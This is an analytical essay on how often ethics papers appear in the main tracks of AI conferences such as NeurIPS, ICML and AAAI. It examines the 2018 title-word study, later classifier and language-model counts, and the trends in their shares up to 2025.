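# Ethics in the main tracks of AI conferences, and whether workshops make up for its absence

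## The claim that ethics was missing from the main tracks

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) publish much of their work at conferences, and a few large ones have most of the prestige. Each has a main track, made up of full papers that pass peer review and enter the official proceedings, as well as smaller events such as workshops. In *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research* (2018), Prates, Avelar and Lamb, three computer scientists at a Brazilian university, tried to measure how often ethics came up at these conferences. They searched the titles of papers going back to 1981 for words such as "privacy", "moral" and "accountability". They found few matches and concluded that ethics had been missing from the main tracks, and that workshops on ethics did not make up for its absence.

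Counting papers can settle part of the claim that ethics was missing from the main tracks. The rest depends on what a main track is for, and on what it means when a subject appears in workshops but hardly at all in the proceedings.

### Why computer scientists publish at conferences

Computing differs from most sciences, where researchers publish finished work in journals and discuss it at conferences. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) advises universities on behalf of the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents North American computing departments and laboratories. It describes peer-reviewed conferences as the field's primary place of publication, "on par with or preferred to journals", and as very competitive, with acceptance rates that can fall below 20%.

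*Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, which David Patterson, Lawrence Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman prepared for CRA in 1999, gave the reasons for the field's preference for conference papers over journal articles. A conference paper reached print in about seven months, compared with one to two years for a journal article. It also received four or five evaluations, while a journal typically obtained two or three, and its authors presented it to their peers. The drawbacks were tight page limits and little time to polish. These reasons applied mainly to experimental researchers, since theorists more often went on to expand their conference papers into journal articles.

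They were writing for the committees that decide on promotion. For a young AI researcher, a paper in the main track of a leading conference helps a career as much as an article in a good journal does in other fields. Machine learning also has respected journals. NeurIPS (2026) invited 88 papers from three of them to be presented at its conference this December, whereas the conference's main track accepted more than five thousand papers the year before.

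Five general conferences come up again and again in the studies of ethics in AI research:

- NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, covers machine learning and neighbouring fields such as neuroscience. It dates from 1987, according to NeurIPS's *About the Conference*, and used the abbreviation NIPS until 2018.
- ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, has met since 1980. ICML's 2025 programme had 3,260 main-track papers and 33 workshops.
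- ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, is the youngest of the five and grew up with deep learning. The Wikipedia article *International Conference on Machine Learning* groups it with NeurIPS and ICML as the three most influential conferences in the field.
- AAAI, the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, takes in the whole of AI, from planning and reasoning to robotics. AAAI names ethics in the scope of its 2027 meeting.
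- IJCAI, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, is equally broad and the oldest. IJCAI met every two years from 1969 and has met every year since 2016.

### The parts of a conference

Authors submit papers to the main track in response to a call, reviewers score and comment on them, and a hierarchy of chairs decides which to accept. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the main track received 21,575 valid submissions, of which the chairs accepted 5,290 (24.52%). The process involved 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs (who each oversee a batch of papers), and 199 senior area chairs above them.

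The 2025 chairs say that space at the venue played almost no part in their decisions, because they accepted fewer papers than the venue could hold. An ethics paper rejected that year was therefore not rejected to make room for a technical one. The chairs also concede that the existing reviewers may lack the expertise to judge topics new to the conference, since the community now draws people from fields as far apart as statistical physics and psychology.

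Some conferences also run dedicated tracks, which are separate streams of reviewed papers on a particular theme. At NeurIPS, each track has its own chairs, committee and criteria. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* requires authors to choose a track at the start and bars them from switching later or submitting the same paper to two tracks. The criteria can differ a lot. AAAI tells reviewers in its track on AI for social impact to consider how well a technique fits a problem of social importance, and not to reward technical novelty alone. A paper that would seem weak in the main track because its method is standard could do well there.

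In a tutorial, an expert or a small team teaches a subject to attendees who work on something else, and nobody submits new research. NeurIPS (2026) chose 19 tutorials from 62 proposals.

Workshops come last in the week and are organised differently from the main tracks. A group of researchers proposes a theme and, if the conference accepts it, gets a room for a day. The group then invites speakers and usually issues its own call for papers and selects among the submissions. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, by Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, allows no more than eight organisers and asks for seven to nine hours of programme. It describes a workshop as an informal place to discuss "work in progress and future directions", and as a way to bring people with a common interest into a community. Organisers must explain why the theme matters and why it needs a workshop now.

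Getting a workshop accepted is about as hard as getting a paper into the main track. NeurIPS accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals for 2026. Reviewers considered scientific merit, the quality of the speakers, the diversity of the line-up and the logistics, and the workshop chairs then tried to balance the programme across research areas. The accepted workshops include some on child safety, privacy and AI for peace, but many more are on agents, robots and scientific applications.

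For anyone counting papers, the most important difference is that all NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival. They do not appear in the proceedings or count as formally published, so their authors can normally submit the work again elsewhere. Zamzmi and colleagues also say that work presented at the main conference should not reappear in a workshop. A count of ethics papers in the NeurIPS proceedings therefore includes none from the workshops, however many workshops on ethics took place.

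### What the three researchers asked

Marcelo Prates, Pedro Avelar and Luís Lamb were computer scientists at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul in Porto Alegre, criticizing their own field. Lamb, a professor of the foundations of computer science and AI, was the university's vice president for research from 2016 to 2018 and afterwards the state's secretary of innovation, science and technology. The three published their paper in September 2018 in the proceedings of the fourth Global Conference on Artificial Intelligence, which was not one of the conferences they had studied.

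Prates and colleagues asked how far AI research had responded to ethical concerns over the decades, and how well the response matched what society was coming to demand. In their account, worry about thinking machines is as old as the field, but during the "AI winter", the long slump that followed the early optimism, computer scientists largely left the subject to philosophers, social scientists and science fiction writers. Then machine learning began to work, and its products reached daily life within about five years. They say people came to fear lost jobs, lost privacy, software that repeats the prejudices in its training data, and accidents with self-driving cars for which nobody is clearly responsible. They thought it was up to AI researchers to provide "safety guarantees to an increasingly anxious public".

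If the history was right, research papers from the 2010s should have shown a revival of interest in ethics. To test this, the researchers collected 110,108 papers from conferences and journals in AI, robotics and general computing, not including ICLR, and counted ethics-related words in the titles. For comparison, they also counted terms from classical AI ("planning", "reasoning") and from newer trends ("deep learning", "self-driving"). At the leading AI conferences, ethics words matched about once per hundred titles or less, far below either of the other groups.

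*Measuring Ethics in AI with AI* (2021), a follow-up by Avelar, Audibert, Lamb and one other colleague, reports that two editions of the AI Index, Stanford University's annual statistical report on the field, used the measure. It also found that the word list missed more than half of the ethics papers in a hand-labelled sample.

### The workshop objection and the reply

In one paragraph of their conclusions, Prates and colleagues write that ethical issues "have not been present at the *main tracks*" of the leading venues (their italics). They are responding to a possible objection that seminars and smaller workshops on ethics in AI "would contradict" the low numbers. They grant that workshops may raise awareness, but say one can argue that ethics research "should have perhaps dedicated tracks alongside the technical contents", given how prominent AI has become in society.

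The authors raise the objection themselves and name no critic who had made it. They expected readers to think of it and wanted to answer it, so it would be a mistake to cite the paragraph as a concession that workshops had filled the gap.

Ethics workshops cannot contradict a count of main-track titles, because the count does not include workshop papers. They might contradict the larger conclusion that Prates and colleagues drew from it, that the AI community had paid ethics "relatively low attention". A community could pay attention to a subject in its workshops and leave little trace of it in its proceedings. Repeating that the main tracks lacked ethics answers this objection only if the main track is the right place to look. Prates and colleagues seem to have believed that it is, and the italics suggest how much weight they put on it, but they never say why.

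With the missing step written in, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Few papers in the main tracks of the leading AI conferences concern ethics.
2. The main track is where a research community's priorities show.
3. Workshops may raise awareness of ethics, but they do not change premise 2.
4. AI has become so important in society that ethics calls for more attention from AI researchers than it has received.
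5. So the leading venues should perhaps have dedicated tracks for ethics.

Premise 1 is a factual claim that counting can settle, once someone has decided which papers are about ethics and how many would be more than "few". The wording in the 2018 paper is stronger than its data, though. Ethical issues had not been wholly absent, since its table for 2017 shows 23 matches in titles at AAAI, IJCAI, NIPS and ICML combined. "Few" is the fair reading, and it agrees with the milder statements elsewhere in the paper's conclusions.

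Premise 1 is easy to confuse with a second factual claim. In 2021, Avelar and colleagues summarised the earlier study as showing that technical papers typically do not analyse the ethical implications of their own results. That may well be true, but a search of titles cannot show it. A paper on face recognition might include two pages on misuse under a purely technical title, and if every paper in the field did the same, the search would still find almost none of them.

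The argument depends most on premise 2, which is an interpretation that no count could prove. The way conferences work does support it. Main-track papers take the most effort, go through outside review, earn the credit that careers depend on and stay on the record, so if researchers cared about ethics as a research problem, one would expect some main-track papers to be about it. But the contents of a main track result from thousands of separate decisions by authors about what to submit and by reviewers about what to accept. A low share of ethics papers could mean that hardly anyone was interested enough to write them, or that reviewers rejected them by a standard suited to technical work. The titles of accepted papers are not enough to show which happened, and Prates and colleagues had no data on rejected papers.

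Premise 3 combines an empirical claim with an interpretation. The empirical claim is that workshops raise awareness. The paper says only that they "may", and it includes no count of workshops or workshop papers. The interpretation is that workshops do not undermine premise 2, which is a judgement about what kind of evidence a workshop provides. Someone could object that workshop chairs ask outright whether a topic is important and timely, while main-track reviewers judge papers one at a time, so the list of workshops is a more deliberate statement of what the community thinks it should discuss. The reply would be that hosting a one-day workshop on a subject takes far less effort than spending a year researching it.

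Premise 4 is normative, though it rests on facts about the spread of AI. The count cannot establish it, because it does not show how much ethics research there ought to be. The comparison with other vocabulary does not supply a target either, and the authors say that the dominance of established technical topics is to be expected. They want more ethics research but do not say how much more. One can also agree that AI's ethical problems deserve more research and still hold that much of it belongs elsewhere, with lawyers and philosophers or at conferences of its own. The authors knew of one such conference, the first AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, and drew part of their word list from its topics, but they mentioned only workshops and smaller events when they considered objections.

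The conclusion, 5, is a cautious recommendation, hedged with "perhaps" and "one can argue". It does not strictly follow from the premises, because someone who accepted all four might prefer to recruit reviewers who can judge ethics papers, so that more of them get into the main track. It is also in some tension with premise 2. A dedicated track would bring ethics into the main conference and the published record, which workshops at NeurIPS do not, but it would have its own chairs and standards, outside the main track. A conference could therefore adopt the proposal in full without changing the number in premise 1, which is the number that matters if priorities really show in the main track.

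## What counts as an ethics paper, and how such papers are counted

Since 2018 researchers have counted ethics papers in at least four ways: searching titles for certain words, training a classifier on labelled examples, using keyword lists with human and machine checks, and having language models code every abstract. The results for general conferences range from about 1% to about 8% of papers. The field changed between the counts, but the researchers also defined ethics differently, and their methods are prone to different errors.

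### Three kinds of paper

A conference might publish three papers about software that screens job applicants. The first discusses whether an employer may reject someone because of a prediction that nobody can explain. The second presents an algorithm that makes the software's error rates equal for men and women, and proves how much this reduces accuracy. The third describes a more accurate screening model and ends with half a page on who might be worse off if employers adopted it.

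The paper on what employers may do is about ethics on any definition, but the paper on the more accurate model is about accuracy, even if it includes half a page of reflection on consequences. Counting such reflections would show how many researchers think about the consequences of their work, not how many work on ethics.

The algorithm for equal error rates is harder to place. People want fairness, privacy and explanation for moral reasons, but researchers can study all of them as mathematics or engineering. One reason to count such work as ethics is that a technical definition of fairness takes a side in a moral dispute. In "Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning", which appeared at NIPS in 2016, Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed a condition that works like this for loans: among people who would in fact repay, the same fraction must get a loan in every group. In symbols,

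P(approved | would repay, group A) = P(approved | would repay, group B)

A bank can satisfy this definition of fairness and still approve very different fractions of the two groups overall, and whether that is just is a moral question. But later researchers can take the definition as given and look only for a faster way to compute it, and their paper may have little to do with justice.

A sensible compromise is to classify papers by their main purpose. An ethics paper is then one whose main subject is a moral or social question about AI, such as discrimination, privacy or accountability. A technical paper also counts if it mainly aims to protect people from a harm of that sort. Excluding all technical papers would test the 2018 claim in a way that is unfair to the conferences, because Prates and colleagues had "privacy" and "security" on their word list, and those words match a lot of technical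 work.

### Hard cases

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that an algorithm's output hardly depends on any one person's data. An algorithm M has it at level ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

Differential privacy with a small ε ensures that someone who sees the output can learn very little about whether a particular person was in the data. The guarantee exists to protect people, but many papers on it read as pure statistics.

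*Whose Safety?* (Silva, with Serena Oduro, 2026) gives explicit rules for cases like this one. The study examines whether AI safety research takes account of harm to Black communities, so it had to separate safety from ethics. It defines ethics as research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, and it counts privacy-preserving learning as ethics. Safety covers misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems, as well as attacks that extract training data from large language models. Work on the reliability of narrower systems is in a separate class.

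The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), uses a wider category, responsible AI. It describes this as the practices and governance meant to make AI systems "safe, fair, and beneficial" and to ensure that they work as intended. Its count covers papers on privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety.

The two schemes and the 2018 word list treat the hard cases very differently:

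| Subject of the paper | 2018 title words | AI Index keywords | Silva and Oduro's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Counted if the title has "privacy", but not for "differentially private" | Privacy | Ethics |
| Adversarial robustness: keeping a model accurate when someone tampers with its input | Counted only with a word such as "fooling" or "secure" | Security and safety | Reliability for narrow image models, safety for language models |
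| Interpretability: working out how a model reaches its outputs | No matching word | Transparency | Safety if it gives general insight into models, ethics if it explains decisions to the people affected |
| Alignment: training a language model to act as its developers or users intend | No matching word | No "alignment" on the published list, so counted only through words such as "safety" | Safety |

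These choices can change a count substantially. Silva and Oduro found that almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML concern privacy. Someone who classifies differential privacy as statistics rather than ethics could therefore cut the count at those two conferences by nearly half, using the same data.

Researchers agree even less on what counts as safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched twelve conferences with 102 ethics keywords and 114 safety keywords, then used a language model to filter the matches. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 of these papers to their own data. They had classified 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers as ethics, but only 27% of the safety papers as safety. Most of the other safety papers were in reliability or general machine learning, because Roytburg and Miller defined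 safety more broadly, to include robustness and uncertainty. The comparison covers only papers that Roytburg and Miller selected, so it doesn't measure how many ethics papers their keywords missed.

A researcher can also classify papers by venue instead of judging each one. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) uses all 1,770 papers in the proceedings of FAccT and AIES, the two main ethics conferences, as its sample of AI ethics research. This suits the paper's purpose of comparing the themes of ethics research with those of safety research. The method can't measure ethics in the main tracks of other conferences, because it would exclude every paper published at NeurIPS, whatever its topic.

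### Searching titles for words

Prates and colleagues drew up a list of words from published accounts of ethical concerns about AI, including a Royal Society report on machine learning. After a trial search, they dropped words that mostly turned up in unrelated titles, such as "control", which roboticists use for control systems, and "social", which usually came from "social networks". They checked the remaining matches by hand, removed those whose context was unrelated to ethics, and divided the number of matches left by the number of titles. A title with two listed words counts twice, so the result is not quite a share of papers.

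The final list has 28 terms. Many are moral terms ("ethical", "morality", "responsibility", "rights"), and others concern work ("unemployment", "workforce") or race ("racism", "racist"). The list also includes "privacy", "security" and "law", and less expected terms such as "sentient" and "fooled". It omits "fairness", "discrimination", "transparency" and "safety". "Bias" appears only in "machine bias", the title of a 2016 ProPublica investigation into software used in criminal sentencing.

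Fairness was becoming a technical research topic at this time, but the titles of papers on it did not always match the list. Neither "Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning", from NIPS 2016, nor "Counterfactual Fairness", from NIPS 2017, contains any of the 28 terms. "Counterfactual Fairness", by Kusner and colleagues, calls a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Prates and colleagues recorded three matches at NIPS in each of those years, so each paper would have raised its year's count by a third. Adding "fairness" to the list would have matched only the 2017 paper. Matching the 2016 paper would have required a term like "equality", which presumably also appears in the titles of papers on equality constraints.

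The search also matched papers that were not about ethics. When Avelar and colleagues later looked at a few of the journal titles that the keywords had matched, they found "Secure program partitioning" and a paper on a "biased square-law sequential detector", and none of them thought either was about ethics. Such false matches may explain an odd figure in the 2018 tables, which show about one match for every three titles in one group of IEEE journals in 1992.

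Prates and colleagues tested whether relying on titles instead of abstracts skewed their comparison of ethics words with other keywords. Among papers for which they had both, 11.53% of the ethics words found in an abstract also appeared in the title, compared with 8.71% of the other keywords. A title search therefore misses most mentions of both kinds, but a slightly smaller share of the ethics words. They argued that counting abstracts throughout would have made ethics look even scarcer relative to the other topics. Taken at face value, the two figures imply that the ratio of other keywords to ethics words would rise by about a third (11.53 / 8.71 ≈ 1.32).

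The reasoning is sound for the words on the list, but the more serious problem was the choice of words, which the test can't assess. It only compares two places to look for the same words, and both percentages start from abstracts that contain at least one of them. A paper that discusses fairness and discrimination throughout without using any of the 28 listed terms is left out of the calculation, so the figure would be 11.53% however many such papers there were.

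Prates and colleagues report that match rates barely changed when they added abstracts for AAAI and NIPS, and they don't explain why. If only about one in nine abstract mentions reaches the title, searching abstracts should produce far more matches than searching titles.

### Training a classifier on labelled papers

In 2021 Avelar and colleagues tried to replace the fixed list with a model that learns from examples. They went about it as follows:

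1. They collected 238,806 papers from the preprint server arXiv and kept those that fell under both "Computers and Society" and an AI category, which left 1,425.
2. They read the titles and abstracts of 200 of these and decided by majority vote which were about ethics. They chose 54.
3. They turned each text into a table of word frequencies, ignoring word order, and tried several kinds of model. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees (here 512), each a short series of tests on how often certain words occur.
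4. One of them labelled 300 more papers to check the model, which gave the same answer 83% of the time.
5. They labelled another 79 papers that the model had found hardest to classify, trained it again, and let it label the rest.

The model did very well in cross-validation, where researchers repeatedly train on part of the labelled data and test on the rest. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.98 on the first 200 papers, which means it ranks a randomly chosen ethics paper above a randomly chosen non-ethics paper 98% of the time. The 83% agreement is less impressive, because a rule that never labelled anything as ethics would have been right for 73% of the first 200 papers.

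A simpler model trained on the same data shows which words affected the classification. "Fairness", "bias" and "discrimination", which the 2018 list lacked but the model learned from the examples, counted in favour of ethics. So did "human", "may" and "how", which reveal very little about a paper's subject. "Privacy", "law" and "employment" had no weight, which Avelar and colleagues attribute to a shortage of papers on these subjects in their examples. In a small check of conference titles, the random forest did not classify "Efficient Methods for Privacy Preserving Face Detection" as an ethics paper, though two thirds of the labellers did.

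The model made worse mistakes on old conference titles. The dataset had only four AAAI titles for 2000, and the model labelled one of them, a quarter of the total, as ethics. That paper was about using AI to control slag foaming in electric furnaces. The model also labelled "Logic Programing in Artificial Intelligence" as ethics. This may be because "AI" was one of the words that counted towards ethics in the simpler model. The word helps to identify ethics papers among papers on computers and society, but not at an AI conference, where almost every paper is about AI.

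Human judgement was also unreliable. The labellers worked independently, and when they reviewed titles on which the two methods disagreed, they rarely all agreed that a paper was about ethics. They doubted that discussion would have settled every case. Because a model's errors are measured against human labels, this disagreement makes the model's accuracy harder to judge.

The study's test of the old keywords is its most useful result for judging the 2018 claim. On the hand-labelled papers, 68% of the papers the keywords matched were about ethics (precision), and the keywords matched 45% of the ethics papers (recall). On the whole set, including the papers the model had labelled, precision was 54% and recall 48%. Avelar and colleagues give the number of hand-labelled papers as 543 in one place and 290 in another, so it is unclear how many papers the main figures are based on. They also searched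 titles and abstracts together, whereas most of the counts in the 2018 study came from titles alone, where recall was probably lower.

### The AI Index's keyword lists

The AI Index no longer uses the 2018 measure. According to the appendix to the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI's team searched the papers of six conferences (AAAI, ICML, ICLR, NeurIPS, FAccT and AIES) for keywords in four groups. People checked the papers that matched the most ambiguous words. For the rest, the team gave each title and abstract to a language model and asked whether the paper belonged in the category.

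The new lists fill the largest gap in the old one. The fairness group includes "discrimination", "group fairness" and "unfairness", and the privacy group includes "differential privacy" and "machine unlearning", which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. Other entries are only loosely related to ethics, such as "causality" in the transparency group and "fraud detection" in the security group. The accuracy of the count depends heavily on whether the language model rejected the irrelevant papers that such words bring in. The published list also seems incomplete, since the appendix gives "bias" as an example of an ambiguous keyword but the word doesn't appear on the list by itself.

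A paper can belong to more than one group, so adding the four groups together overstates the total. In 2025 the sum is 1,756, which is 15% more than the 1,521 separate papers. More than a third of the separate papers are in security and safety, so someone interested in ethics in the narrower sense has to break the total down by group first.

The appendix gives no precision, recall or rate of agreement between checkers. However, the report also applies its method to conferences devoted to ethics, which provides a rough test. The method classed 67% of the papers at FAccT 2025 and 55% of those at AIES 2025 as responsible AI, although nearly all of them should be relevant. Some of the papers it left out may concern labour, regulation or the environment, for which the lists have few words or none. The method may well miss ethics papers at general conferences too.

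### Coding abstracts with language models

Silva and Oduro classified papers with language models instead of keywords, because the same word can mean different things. "Bias" may be a statistical term or a social one, and "alignment" may refer to human values or to lining up two images. Their sample was all 69,290 main-track papers with a usable abstract from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, excluding workshops and separate dataset tracks.

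In the first stage, a cheap model assigned each paper to ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning based on its title and abstract. Its instructions were to choose ethics or safety when in doubt, because a later stage could remove papers kept by mistake but not recover those dropped by mistake. The model kept 5,202 papers as ethics and 3,172 as safety.

In the second stage, a related model reviewed these papers again using much longer instructions, which included worked examples of borderline cases. It scored how central the ethical or safety concern was to each paper: 1 for a side note, 2 for a "co-equal goal", and 3 for the main goal. Removing the papers that scored 1 left 4,226 ethics papers. This cutoff separates papers about ethics from papers that only mention their effects, though a "co-equal goal" is a looser standard than a main subject.

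To see how far the results depended on the choice of model, Silva and Oduro repeated both stages on samples with a model from another company. They report Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In the first stage, the models agreed on whether to keep a paper 98% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89. Because each model dropped nearly nine papers in ten, they would have agreed about 78% of the time by chance.

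On the centrality test, the models agreed 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.46. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 72%. Since the first model passed 77% of papers, they also imply that the second passed roughly 90%, so most of the disagreement came from papers that only the second model passed. Silva and Oduro note that kappa drops sharply when one answer is much more common than the other, and that Gwet's AC1, another measure of agreement, is 0.79. They still call this the weakest label in the study. The test removed almost a fifth of the ethics candidates, so a more lenient rater would have produced a noticeably larger count.

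Both kappas measure agreement between two language models, which can make the same mistake. The only human check was by one of the two researchers, who looked only at papers on which the models disagreed. This researcher sided with the study's model in 29 of 34 cases on the centrality test, but in only 12 of 30 on the first screen. In the other 18, the model had kept a paper that the researcher would have dropped, such as one about bias in the statistical sense. The instructions made this kind of error more likely. But nobody labelled a random sample of the papers that both models had rejected, so there is no figure for recall.

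### Correcting a count for its errors

If someone has measured how often a method goes wrong, they can use that to correct its results. Let p be the true share of ethics papers and R the method's recall. Let F be its false-positive rate, the fraction of papers on other subjects that it wrongly labels as ethics. The share it reports, q, is made up of the ethics papers it finds and the other papers it includes by mistake:

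q = R × p + F × (1 − p)

Rearranging gives the true share:

p = (q − F) / (R − F)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

If 20 of 1,000 papers are ethics papers, a keyword search of the titles with 45% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate will, on average, find 9 of the 20 and wrongly include 4.9 of the other 980. The total is 13.9 papers, or 1.39%. The formula corrects this to the true share of 2%: (0.0139 − 0.005) / (0.45 − 0.005) = 0.02.

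The two kinds of error partly cancel out, so the raw count is closer to the truth than a recall of 45% would suggest. Dividing the count by the recall, which is the obvious correction, would give 31 papers instead of 20. The formula is only as good as the error rates that go into it, however, and when ethics papers are rare a small change in the false-positive rate makes a big difference. Here are the estimates for the same 13.9 reported papers under different assumptions:

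| Recall | False-positive rate | Estimated ethics papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0% | 31 |
| 45% | 0.5% | 20 |
| 45% | 1% | 9 |
| 25% | 0.5% | 36 |

Precision depends on how common ethics papers are, so we can't assume from the published precision of 68% that about two thirds of the 2018 matches at AAAI or NIPS were real. In the example above, 9 of the 13.9 reported papers are real, a precision of 65%. But 27% of the first 200 papers that Avelar and colleagues labelled were about ethics. In 1,000 papers with that proportion, the same search, with the same error rates, would find about 122 of the 270 ethics papers and wrongly report fewer than 4 others, a precision of 97%. The precision is higher only because there are more ethics papers to find and fewer others to confuse with them.

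The false-positive rate also differs between collections. If 27% of the hand-labelled papers were about ethics, a recall of 45% and a precision of 68% imply that the keywords wrongly matched about 8% of the rest. At a general conference with 20 ethics papers in 1,000, that rate would produce 77 false matches and a reported share of nearly 9%. Prates and colleagues found shares of around 1% or lower at the leading AI conferences, so the false-positive rate there must have been far lower. This is to be expected, because words like "society", "law" and "employment" are common in papers on computers and society, whatever their subject, but rare in the titles of papers on optimisation. The 2018 team had also removed irrelevant matches by hand.

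The error rates published in 2021 can't be used to correct the 2018 figures with any confidence. For that, someone would have to draw a random sample of titles from the conferences themselves, including titles with none of the listed words, and label them by hand. Since around 2% of papers are ethics papers, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about 20, which is very few for estimating recall.

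## The share of main-track papers about ethics, from the 1980s to 2025

In 2025, about 4% of the papers at the large general conferences were about ethics, excluding AI safety. With safety included, the figure was close to 11%. In 2017, a search of paper titles at the leading AI conferences for the words in the 2018 study gave less than one match per hundred titles. These figures come from different methods and partly from different conferences, so they can't be compared to measure growth. That requires a single count followed from year to year. All the counts that run past 2017 show a steep rise in the number of ethics papers and a much smaller change in their share of all papers.

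### Title words from 1981 to 2017

Prates and colleagues took 59,352 of their 110,108 papers from conferences. Most of the conference papers (34,373) were from two robotics conferences, ICRA and IROS. The other 24,979 were from the four general conferences in the study, AAAI, IJCAI, NIPS and ICML.

The yearly matches in the study's table total 118 for these four conferences, or about one for every 210 titles. Only 9 date from before 2000, and 88 date from 2010 or later. AAAI and IJCAI account for 95 of the 118 matches, although they published only about 60% of the papers. ICML had one match in 2000 and then none until 2015. Matches were rarer at the robotics conferences, with 51 in more than 34,000 titles.

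The researchers plotted five-year averages, none of which exceeded 0.012 matches per title. Some single years were higher, such as 2011 for AAAI (0.019, from six matches) and 1994 for ICML (0.023, from one match). With numbers this small, a change from one year to the next means very little. For example, AAAI's drop from 12 matches in 2016 to 8 in 2017 could easily have happened by chance.

The remark that ethical issues "have not been present" in the main tracks is stronger than the authors' own description of the trend. They saw signs of growing interest in ethics at AAAI and IJCAI and called the data for the other conferences inconclusive.

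A few cells in the published tables can't be right. For AAAI in 2004, the table has two matches and an average of 1 match per title, which would mean the conference published only two papers that year. The intended average was probably 0.01. IJCAI has an entry for 2010, when it didn't meet. In the table for journals, one group of IEEE journals has between 0.05 and 0.32 matches per title in every year from 1990 on, but the text gives 0.08 as the maximum for journals, and averaging over five years doesn't remove the conflict. None of these errors affects the conference figures for 2017.

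### The same titles, sorted by a classifier

Avelar and colleagues later ran their random forest on the same conference titles. Here are the results of both methods for 2017:

| Conference | Matches with the 2018 words | Matches per 100 titles | Share the classifier labelled as ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | 8 | 1.0 | 3.0% |
| IJCAI | 9 | 1.1 | 2.8% |
| NIPS | 3 | 0.4 | 1.6% |
| ICML | 3 | 0.7 | 0.7% |

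The classifier's figures are 2.5 to 4 times as high as the word search's, except at ICML, where the two agree. Across the four conferences, the classifier classes roughly 2% of main-track papers as about ethics.

Both methods found more ethics papers at AAAI and IJCAI in the later 2010s than around 2010. At AAAI, the share of papers the classifier labelled as ethics rose from 1.0% in 2010 to 3.0% in 2017. At NIPS, the word search found three matches in both 2016 and 2017, but the classifier's share rose from 0.5% to 1.6%. The rise may come from the arrival of fairness research, which the classifier had learned to recognise and the 2018 word list could not detect. But 1.6% of the 2017 programme is only about a dozen papers, and the classifier was known to make mistakes on titles.

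The two methods give opposite results for earlier decades. The classifier labelled 5.0% of IJCAI titles in 1985 and 4.0% of AAAI titles in 1990 as ethics, more than in 2017. These figures would mean that interest in ethics peaked in the period when, according to Prates and colleagues, computer scientists had abandoned the subject. More likely, general words such as "AI" and "human" caused the classifier to mislabel titles, but nobody has checked this by labelling a sample of the old titles by hand.

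The results also depend on whether the methods are applied to titles or abstracts. When Avelar and colleagues ran both methods on abstracts, the classifier again found more ethics papers than the word search at AAAI in most years. At NeurIPS it found far fewer, the opposite of what one would expect from the results for titles.

The share before 2010 is uncertain, but neither method gives a figure above 5% for any of the four conferences in any year, excluding AAAI in 2000, when the dataset had only four titles.

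### More papers, but a low average

Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2021 Report* (2021) continued the word search with data from the Brazilian team. It used the same six conferences, including the two on robotics, and the same 28 words. According to the text, the number of papers on ethics more than doubled between 2015 and 2020, but the captions of both charts give 2019 as the last year, so the data probably end there too. The text also refers to papers "submitted", but the team searched the titles of published papers.

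The same page reports that the average number of matches per title "remains low over the years". The two findings are compatible because the conferences were growing fast. NeurIPS grew from about 700 papers in 2017 to 1,898 in 2020, so if its number of ethics papers had doubled in that time, their share would still have fallen.

### Responsible AI from 2019 to 2025

Using its newer method and the wider category of responsible AI, Stanford HAI counted 329 papers in 2019 and 1,521 in 2025. The count covers four general conferences and two ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES. Responsible AI papers made up 8.0% of the 2025 papers at AAAI and NeurIPS, 7.7% at ICML and 7.6% at ICLR. Stanford HAI describes the proportion at the general conferences as flat since 2019, except at AAAI, where it fell from around 13% in 2024 to 8% in 2025.

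Silva and Oduro counted all accepted main-track papers at the same six conferences from 2020 on, so their totals can be used to estimate the overall share for each year:

| Year | Responsible AI papers (Stanford HAI) | All accepted papers (Silva and Oduro) | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 489 | 5,417 | 9.0% |
| 2021 | 644 | 6,253 | 10.3% |
| 2022 | 696 | 6,646 | 10.5% |
| 2023 | 992 | 8,580 | 11.6% |
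| 2024 | 1,278 | 11,738 | 10.9% |
| 2025 | 1,521 | 15,945 | 9.5% |

The estimates are above 8% because they include FAccT and AIES. They are also rough, since the two teams may not have included the same papers, but the totals seem to match fairly well. Applying the AI Index's 2025 percentages to Silva and Oduro's totals for each conference gives about 1,480 responsible AI papers, close to the published 1,521.

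The number of responsible AI papers rose every year, but their estimated share peaked in 2023 and fell in both of the next two years. Between 2024 and 2025, their number grew by 19%, while the number of all accepted papers grew by 36%. Stanford HAI's text leads with the 19%, which on its own gives the wrong idea of how the subject was doing relative to others.

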